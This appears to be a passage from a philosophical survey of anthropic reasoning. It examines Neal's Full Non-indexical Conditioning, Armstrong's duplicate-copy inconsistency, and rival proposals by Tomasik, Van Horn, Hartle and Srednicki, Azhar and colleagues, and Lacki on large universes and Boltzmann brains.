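Neal has a much better defence of FNC's preference for more densely populated universes. He imagines a companion who has all the information you have and with whom you ought to agree, like the mother in the sailor's case. He applies this test to Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets can form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. If this region contains 1 per cent of the stars, FNC favours the rival theory, on which such planets form everywhere, by a hundred to one, as long as you don't know where in the galaxy the sun is.

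Suppose that conscious beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, including the sun. They exist whichever theory is true, and they don't know where the sun is either. When they discover that their star has an inhabited planet, they gain ordinary evidence against Marochnik's theory, also by a factor of a hundred. We know everything they know, so it would be odd for us to disagree with them.

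There is also a limit to how far a higher density of intelligent species can raise the chance that someone with your memories exists. In a crowded galaxy, another species would probably have colonised the Earth or made itself known before you were born. Let $p$ measure how readily intelligent species arise, $f$ how readily they interfere with others, and $V$ the region of space and time from which they could have reached us. In Neal's simple model, the chance that someone with your memories exists is proportional to $p\,e^{-fpV}$, which rises with $p$ only until the expected number of interfering species, $fpV$, reaches one.

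Neither defence justifies preferring a larger universe. Regions too distant to affect us can't interfere with us, however many species they contain. A larger universe also has more star-beings as well as more humans, so any given star-being is just as likely to find an inhabited planet nearby in a small universe as in a large one. If the star-beings use FNC, they will favour the larger universe by a trillion to one and find this as hard to believe as we do. Neal concedes that no plausible story about companions supports this preference.

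### Copies that stop being identical

Natural duplicates require a vast universe, but this doesn't protect FNC if someone makes duplicates on purpose. Armstrong (2019) used such a case in *Anthropics* to argue that FNC is inconsistent over time.

Suppose there is either one of you or three, with equal probability. The copies start with identical memories and never communicate. Each then sees ten random bits, which are like ten flips of a coin. Before anyone sees a bit, someone with your memories is certain to exist either way, so FNC leaves the probability of a single copy at 1/2. Then you see your ten bits. The chance that someone sees that exact sequence is 1/1024 if there is one copy and $1-(1023/1024)^3$, or nearly 3/1024, if there are three. The probability that there is only one copy becomes

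$$\frac{1/1024}{1/1024+1-(1023/1024)^3}\approx 0.2502$$

Any other sequence would have given the same result, so you know beforehand that your probability will fall from 1/2 to about 1/4. This can't happen in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, because your present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after looking.

The change also runs backwards. If the copies forget their bits, the probability climbs again:

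| Random bits each copy remembers | Probability that there is only one copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.250 |

This is a small-scale version of the levelling-off of $1-e^{-m}$. Before the random bits appear, each copy is certain to have your memories, so extra copies don't raise the probability that someone has them. Each bit then halves a copy's chance of matching you, until matches are rare enough for each copy to add its full chance to that probability, as each subject did in the coin-flip experiment.

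The usual Bayesian guarantee fails because it applies only to pieces of evidence that exclude one another. "Someone saw this sequence" can be true of several sequences at once, as in the coin-flip experiment.

Some commenters on *Anthropics* replied that the trouble isn't special to FNC. One compared it to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a subject once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erases her memory of the first waking. Another answered that in Armstrong's case nobody loses memories or is duplicated between the two judgements, which seems right. A commenter also suggested that the two probabilities answer slightly different questions, but didn't say what the questions were.

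Armstrong had argued in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* that SIA has a similar fault. Someone tosses a coin and duplicates you at once if it lands tails, or after a minute if it lands heads. SIA gives tails two-to-one odds during that minute and even odds afterwards. A commenter objected that you lose information when you are duplicated, since you no longer know that you are the original, and that probabilities may shift predictably when you lose information. This defence doesn't work for FNC, because the copies in the ten-bit case only gain information. Another commenter was willing to give up the Bayesian guarantee. Armstrong replied that your beliefs are incoherent if you accept one set of odds while knowing you will accept another in a minute.

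Neal partly answers this in his discussion of Sleeping Beauty, where he points out that two wakings would never feel identical, because a fly on the wall might crawl up on one day and down on the other. Real copies would also start to differ almost immediately, and the probability FNC assigns would settle near 1/4 before they had time to think about it. This makes the inconsistency hard to encounter in practice, but FNC still gives the wrong sort of answer for copies that really are identical.

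The inconsistency could also cost you money. Before seeing the bits, each copy would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is only one copy of you. Afterwards, each would sell it for about 25 cents, a sure loss however many copies there are. One reply to Armstrong's earlier post was to combine FNC with a decision rule under which you choose for all your identical copies at once. Before the bits appear, buying at a price of $x$ dollars then gains $1-x$ if you are alone and loses $3x$ if there are three of you. The expected gain and loss are equal at 25 cents, which is also the price after the copies have diverged. This removes the sure loss, but only because the price at which you should bet is no longer set by the probability of 1/2.

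## Proposals for reasoning when duplicates exist

Suppose the universe is large enough to contain a trillion people with your memories if the background radiation is at 2.7 K, and a thousand if it is at 3.1 K. Someone with your memories is certain to exist either way, so under FNC your reading of 2.7 K is not evidence for either temperature. Several writers have tried to explain how such a reading could still count as evidence in universes like this one.

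### Counting the matches

The simplest change is to weight each theory by the expected number of matching observers instead of the chance that there is at least one. If the expected numbers under two theories are a trillion and a thousand, their weights are in the ratio of a billion to one, and this ratio is the same for a universe of any finite size. SIA and SSA together give the same weighting, so it needs no reference class. It also removes the inconsistency in Armstrong's case of the three copies. The hypothesis that there are three copies gets three times the weight of the hypothesis that there is one, so the probability that you are the only copy is 1/4 both before and after the copies see their random bits.

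The drawback is that the preference for larger universes no longer levels off. A universe a trillion times larger than another gets a trillion times the weight, however large the smaller one already is. If you give any positive probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of you, you become certain that it is real.

In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Brian Tomasik considers a universe tiled with only copies of your brain. He thinks it deserves a very low prior probability, because a description of your brain is probably much longer than the basic laws of physics. If the description took an extra 10,000 bits, and each bit halved the prior, the tiled universe would need about $10^{3010}$ times as many copies to offset the lower prior. Extra copies can still outweigh this penalty because, as Tomasik notes elsewhere in the essay, some enormous numbers are very simple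 to specify, so a theory can add copies much faster than it adds bits.

In an infinite universe, both theories predict infinitely many matches, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. You could count the matches in a finite region and let the region grow, but the answer may depend on how it grows. Tomasik cites the physicist Alan Guth's example of some models of inflation, in which the number of new universes multiplies by about $e^{10^{37}}$ every second. If you count everything up to a given time, young universes outnumber old ones so heavily that you should expect yours to be as young as possible. Guth suspects that this way of counting is wrong. Cosmologists call the search for a better one the measure problem.

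### Where you are and which universe exists

Tomasik agrees with Neal that you should condition on everything you know, but he is unconvinced by Neal's case for hoping that the universe is too small for duplicates. For large universes, he first proposed a principle of indifference, under which you are equally likely to be any of the observers you can't tell apart from yourself.

Indifference among matching observers works if the temperature varies from place to place. Suppose a single universe has a trillion matching observers in regions at 2.7 K and a thousand in regions at 3.1 K. Your odds of being in a 2.7 K region should then be a billion to one. But in Bostrom's example the temperature is the same throughout each universe, and you want to know which of two universes is real. Indifference spreads your probability over the matching observers within each universe, but it doesn't determine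 how to divide probability between the universes, so the factor by which your evidence favors one over the other is still one.

Tomasik supposes that every possible kind of universe exists, and so tries to turn questions about which universe exists into questions about where you are. You then learn from a discovery in physics which kind you live in. But you couldn't distinguish a theory on which universes like ours make up 99 per cent of the total from one on which they make up a fraction of $10^{-1000}$. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out to him that the same problem arises in logic. If you work through a proof, someone with your memories would think they had reached the same conclusion even if it were false, so reaching it gives you no reason to believe it, a problem Tomasik calls severe.

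He also considers treating what you perceive as a random sample of all the physical stuff in the universe. This favours theories on which a larger *fraction* of the universe matches what you see. It restores the factor of a billion if the two universes are the same size, and making both larger changes nothing. But it also penalises empty space. If two theories predict exactly the same people but one adds $10^{100}$ times as much lifeless volume, you should be almost certain that the larger one is false before making any astronomical observations. You should also be nearly certain that the universe won't expand forever. These conclusions are as presumptuous as SIA's.

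In February 2015 Tomasik added an ending in which he described most of his earlier reasoning as partly confused. He now holds, drawing on ideas from Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai, that you are all your identical copies at once, so there is nothing to be indifferent about. He concludes that you should keep your prior probabilities and choose whatever has the best results across all the copies. For example, you should act as if the radiation is at 2.7 K, because the copies for whom this is true can make use of it, while a Boltzmann brain vanishes before its mistake does much harm.

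That argument doesn't cover ordinary errors. An astronomer with a faulty instrument survives for years and keeps acting on the false reading. We can discount such astronomers only because there are so few of them.

### Changing the stakes instead of the probabilities

Kevin Van Horn made a proposal of this kind to Neal on LessWrong, in a comment in *All of ksvanhorn's Comments + Replies*. He imagines $N$ experimenters throughout the universe, with $N$ so large that someone is practically certain to have your data and memories whichever theory is true. FNC then barely changes your probabilities. But if you weight each payoff by the number of experimenters in exactly your position, the best choice doesn't depend on $N$.

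Suppose you think the two temperatures equally likely before the reading, and someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the radiation is at 2.7 K and loses $1,000 if it is at 3.1 K. FNC still gives even odds after the reading, so the bet looks terrible. But every matching observer will decide as you do. If the truth is 2.7 K, a trillion of you win a dollar each. If it is 3.1 K, a thousand of you lose $1,000 each, a total of a million dollars. You should therefore accept, and keep accepting such bets until the possible loss reaches a billion dollars, which is also where a single observer in a small universe would stop.

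The general reason is that the chance of at least one match, multiplied by the expected number of matches *given* that there is at least one, is just the expected number of matches:

$$\left(1-e^{-m}\right)\times\frac{m}{1-e^{-m}} = m$$

Van Horn had already worked through a small version in his post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*. Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes (once on heads, twice on tails), she can take a bet that pays $h$ on heads and $t$ on tails. Let $p$ be the chance that a given waking produces exactly the experiences she is having now, independently of the other waking. With a fair coin, her payoffs weighted by their probabilities add up to

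$$\tfrac12\left[p\,h+2p(1-p)\,t+p^2(2t)\right]=\tfrac{p}{2}\,(h+2t)$$

The last term in the brackets covers the case in which both wakings feel the same, so she necessarily makes the same choice twice. Since $p$ only multiplies the total, it does not affect whether she should accept.

Van Horn's scheme also helps with an objection from the commenter AlexMennen. FNC treats two identical copies very differently from two copies that differ only by an imperceptible shift of a dot in their field of vision, and it seems wrong for such a small difference to matter so much. Under Van Horn's scheme, moving the dot still changes the probabilities but not the choices.

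Because the weights are the same as in counting matches, the preference for larger universes returns, now as a preference for *acting* as if the universe is large. Tomasik accepts this because your choices do more good if there are more copies of you, and you can take that into account without believing that a large universe is more probable. He warns against counting the copies in both the probabilities and the payoffs. Suppose a coin has a 3/4 chance of heads, heads creates one copy of you and tails creates two, and each copy gains one unit for a correct guess. Guessing heads is worth 0.75 units on average and guessing tails 0.5. If you double the odds on tails because it makes more copies, and then double the payoff for the same reason, you will wrongly guess tails.

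Neal replied that the proposal needs a "non-indexical morality", in which you may care more about people very like you than about others, but can't favour yourself over your near-copies. If you care only about your own winnings and not the other copies', you should refuse the bet with even odds. Neal thought it strange that morality should have anything to do with probability, though he allowed that "maybe it does".

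Neal objected to reference classes because an ethical judgement could change someone's factual beliefs. Van Horn's scheme avoids that, since the ethics affect only what you do. But an astronomer who only wants to know the temperature is left with the odds she started with. Another commenter in the thread thought this threw out the whole concept of probability in such universes, which seems right.

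Neal expects that if FNC needs modifying for very large universes, the modified rule will still give the same answer for Sleeping Beauty. Van Horn's proposal keeps that answer because it doesn't modify the probabilities.

### At least one copy, or a typical copy

Physicists have had much the same argument about quantum cosmology. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, held that all we know from our data is that they occur at least once in the universe. Their example is a universe that goes through $N$ cycles, each either red or blue, with a chance $p_E$ that any cycle contains an observer. You see red. If a theory makes $N_R$ of the cycles red, the chance that someone sees red is

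$$1-(1-p_E)^{N_R}$$

This has the same form and limit as FNC's formula. When observers are rare, it favors a theory on which every cycle is red over one on which one in a thousand is red by a factor of a thousand. When $N_R$ is very large on both theories, the factor falls to one. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result, but Neal treats it as a sign that something is missing.

Hartle and Srednicki object to reasoning as if some physical process had picked us at random, which they call the selection fallacy. In their example, one theory predicts that intelligent beings far more numerous than humans live in Jupiter's atmosphere, and another predicts that there are none. They argue that it would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it makes humans atypical.

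Don Page replied in *Typicality Defended* (2007). He agrees that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us untypical, but he would consider only theories whose probabilities for all the possible data add up to one. "At least one" probabilities break this rule. In the universe with a trillion matches, the 2.7 K theory makes it practically certain that someone with your other memories reads 2.7 K and that someone with them reads 3.1 K, so the two probabilities add up to about two. If you instead use the proportion of people who get each reading, the probabilities add up to one and the factor of a billion returns. But this requires an assumption about how much each copy counts that isn't part of the physical theory.

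Srednicki and Hartle made that assumption explicit in *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009). They test a theory together with a "xerographic distribution", which gives the probability, for each copy of us the theory predicts, that we are that copy. If you treat yourself as typical of all the observers in the red and blue universe, the evidence favors the all-red theory by a factor of $N/N_R$, however large the universe is. But they also allow other distributions and use the data to choose between them. As *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) explains, they assume that the prior for the distribution is independent of the prior for the theory.

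This gives away most of what the distribution was meant to restore. Suppose you are unsure whether to treat yourself as typical of everyone who had your memories just before the reading, or only of those who then read 2.7 K:

| True temperature | Whom you treat yourself as typical of | Probability of your reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | Everyone with your earlier memories | 0.999999999 |
| 2.7 K | Only those who read 2.7 K | 1 |
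| 3.1 K | Everyone with your earlier memories | 0.000000001 |
| 3.1 K | Only those who read 2.7 K | 1 |

If all four combinations start out equally likely, the reading practically eliminates the third and leaves the other three equally likely. The 2.7 K theory then has a probability of 2/3, so the reading has doubled its odds instead of multiplying them by a billion.

Azhar and colleagues argue that such freedom would make empirical science practically impossible, because you could rescue almost any theory by supposing that you are one of its rare exceptions. They require a uniform distribution over everyone who shares your beliefs. Before you look at the instrument, this group includes people who will read 2.7 K and people who will read 3.1 K. Nearly all of them will read 2.7 K under the first theory, compared with one in a billion under the second. Your reading therefore counts fully as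 evidence in a finite universe of any size.

To answer the charge of a selection fallacy, they imagine five clones in numbered rooms. Each clone has one number for its order of creation and another that the experimenters assign at random. The first number isn't random, but a clone who knows neither has no better basis for guessing one than the other. If the cloning is repeated a hundred times and every clone can win $10 or lose $1 on each guess, 99.77 per cent of them come out ahead, whichever kind of number they guess.

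They also offer a textbook problem about urns. One urn holds two white balls and eight black, and the other holds eight white and two black. You pick an urn at random and draw a white ball, so the chance that you picked the first urn is 1/5. If you used only the fact that the urn you picked contains a white ball, the chance would stay at 1/2. This problem is less persuasive than the clone example because everyone agrees that a hand drew the ball, while Hartle and Srednicki deny that anything drew us from the universe.

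A better argument is that treating yourself as typical maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. If everyone trusts their reading of the radiation, all but one in a billion will be right whichever theory is true. Both this argument and Van Horn's weighting depend on a rule's results for all the observers who follow it, but this argument uses the proportion who succeed instead of the total number, so large universes get no extra weight.

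Azhar and colleagues weight universes by the number of matching observers when a single theory allows several universes. Suppose a theory gives a 1/3 chance of a universe with one observer who matches you and is about to have a heart attack, and a 2/3 chance of a universe with two matching observers, only one of whom is about to have one. They put your risk at $(1/3+2/3)/(1/3+4/3)$, or 3/5. *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010) instead gives each of $n$ copies a probability of $1/n$, so the number of copies cancels and only the chance that at least one exists matters. On that rule your risk would be 2/3.

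They say that their weighting doesn't commit them to SIA, because it applies within a theory and never raises the prior of a theory that predicts more observers. This avoids the trillion-to-one preference between rival cosmologies. But if one theory says that a random event made the universe either small or a trillion times larger, with equal chances, they favour the larger universe by a trillion to one. If instead there are two equally plausible theories, one predicting the small universe and the other the large one, they favour neither. It is unclear why the way we divide possibilities into theories should matter so much.

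Lacki, who cites Neal, rejects any rule that penalises a theory in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it contains, because a universe with $10^{42}$ different observers would then start at a disadvantage of $10^{42}$ to one against a universe that contains only you. He instead spells out each theory in finer physical detail, including what happens at each location. You work out what your observation would imply if you were at a given location, and use what you know about your position only to weight these provisional answers. For the radiation, the answer is the same at every location. A *particular* astronomer is a billion times more likely to read 2.7 K if that is the true temperature, so the weighted average is also a billion to one. Lacki's method adds to FNC the step of treating yourself as one particular observer before you know which one you are.

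### Whether you are a Boltzmann brain

FNC can't determine whether you are a freak observer, because it excludes indexical information. In the earlier case of one evolved human and a thousand Boltzmann brains with your memories, indifference gives odds of a thousand to one that you are a Boltzmann brain.

Tomasik tries to show that Boltzmann brains would be the minority. He estimates that there are at most about $10^{10^{10}}$ lifeless universes for every one that can support life, and that each has room for $10^{64}$ brains. He puts the chance of a brain like yours forming in any one place at about $10^{-10^{16}}$. The expected number of random copies is therefore far smaller than $10^{-10^{15}}$, while his estimate for evolved copies in the one habitable universe is about $10^{-10^5}$. This calculation counts each brain-sized place only once, and Tomasik acknowledges that random copies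 would outnumber evolved ones in a universe that lasts forever.

Srednicki and Hartle would keep a theory dominated by Boltzmann brains and adopt a xerographic distribution that puts us near a big bang, where evolved observers are. Azhar and colleagues reply that you could use the same method to predict any temperature you liked for the background radiation. They think there is no sound way to show that such a theory is false, but also no point in pursuing one. If it is true, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, and your apparent knowledge of physics is an accident. They agree with the physicist Sean Carroll that such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", which is the instability that Elga examines.

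In *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain* (2024), Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield give a Bayesian argument that you should never become confident of being a Boltzmann brain. They argue that even if your evidence confirms that you have vast numbers of Boltzmann-brain duplicates, it doesn't confirm that you are one. Their view is hard to combine with indifference, under which each additional duplicate makes you less likely to be the evolved human. FNC is compatible with either view.
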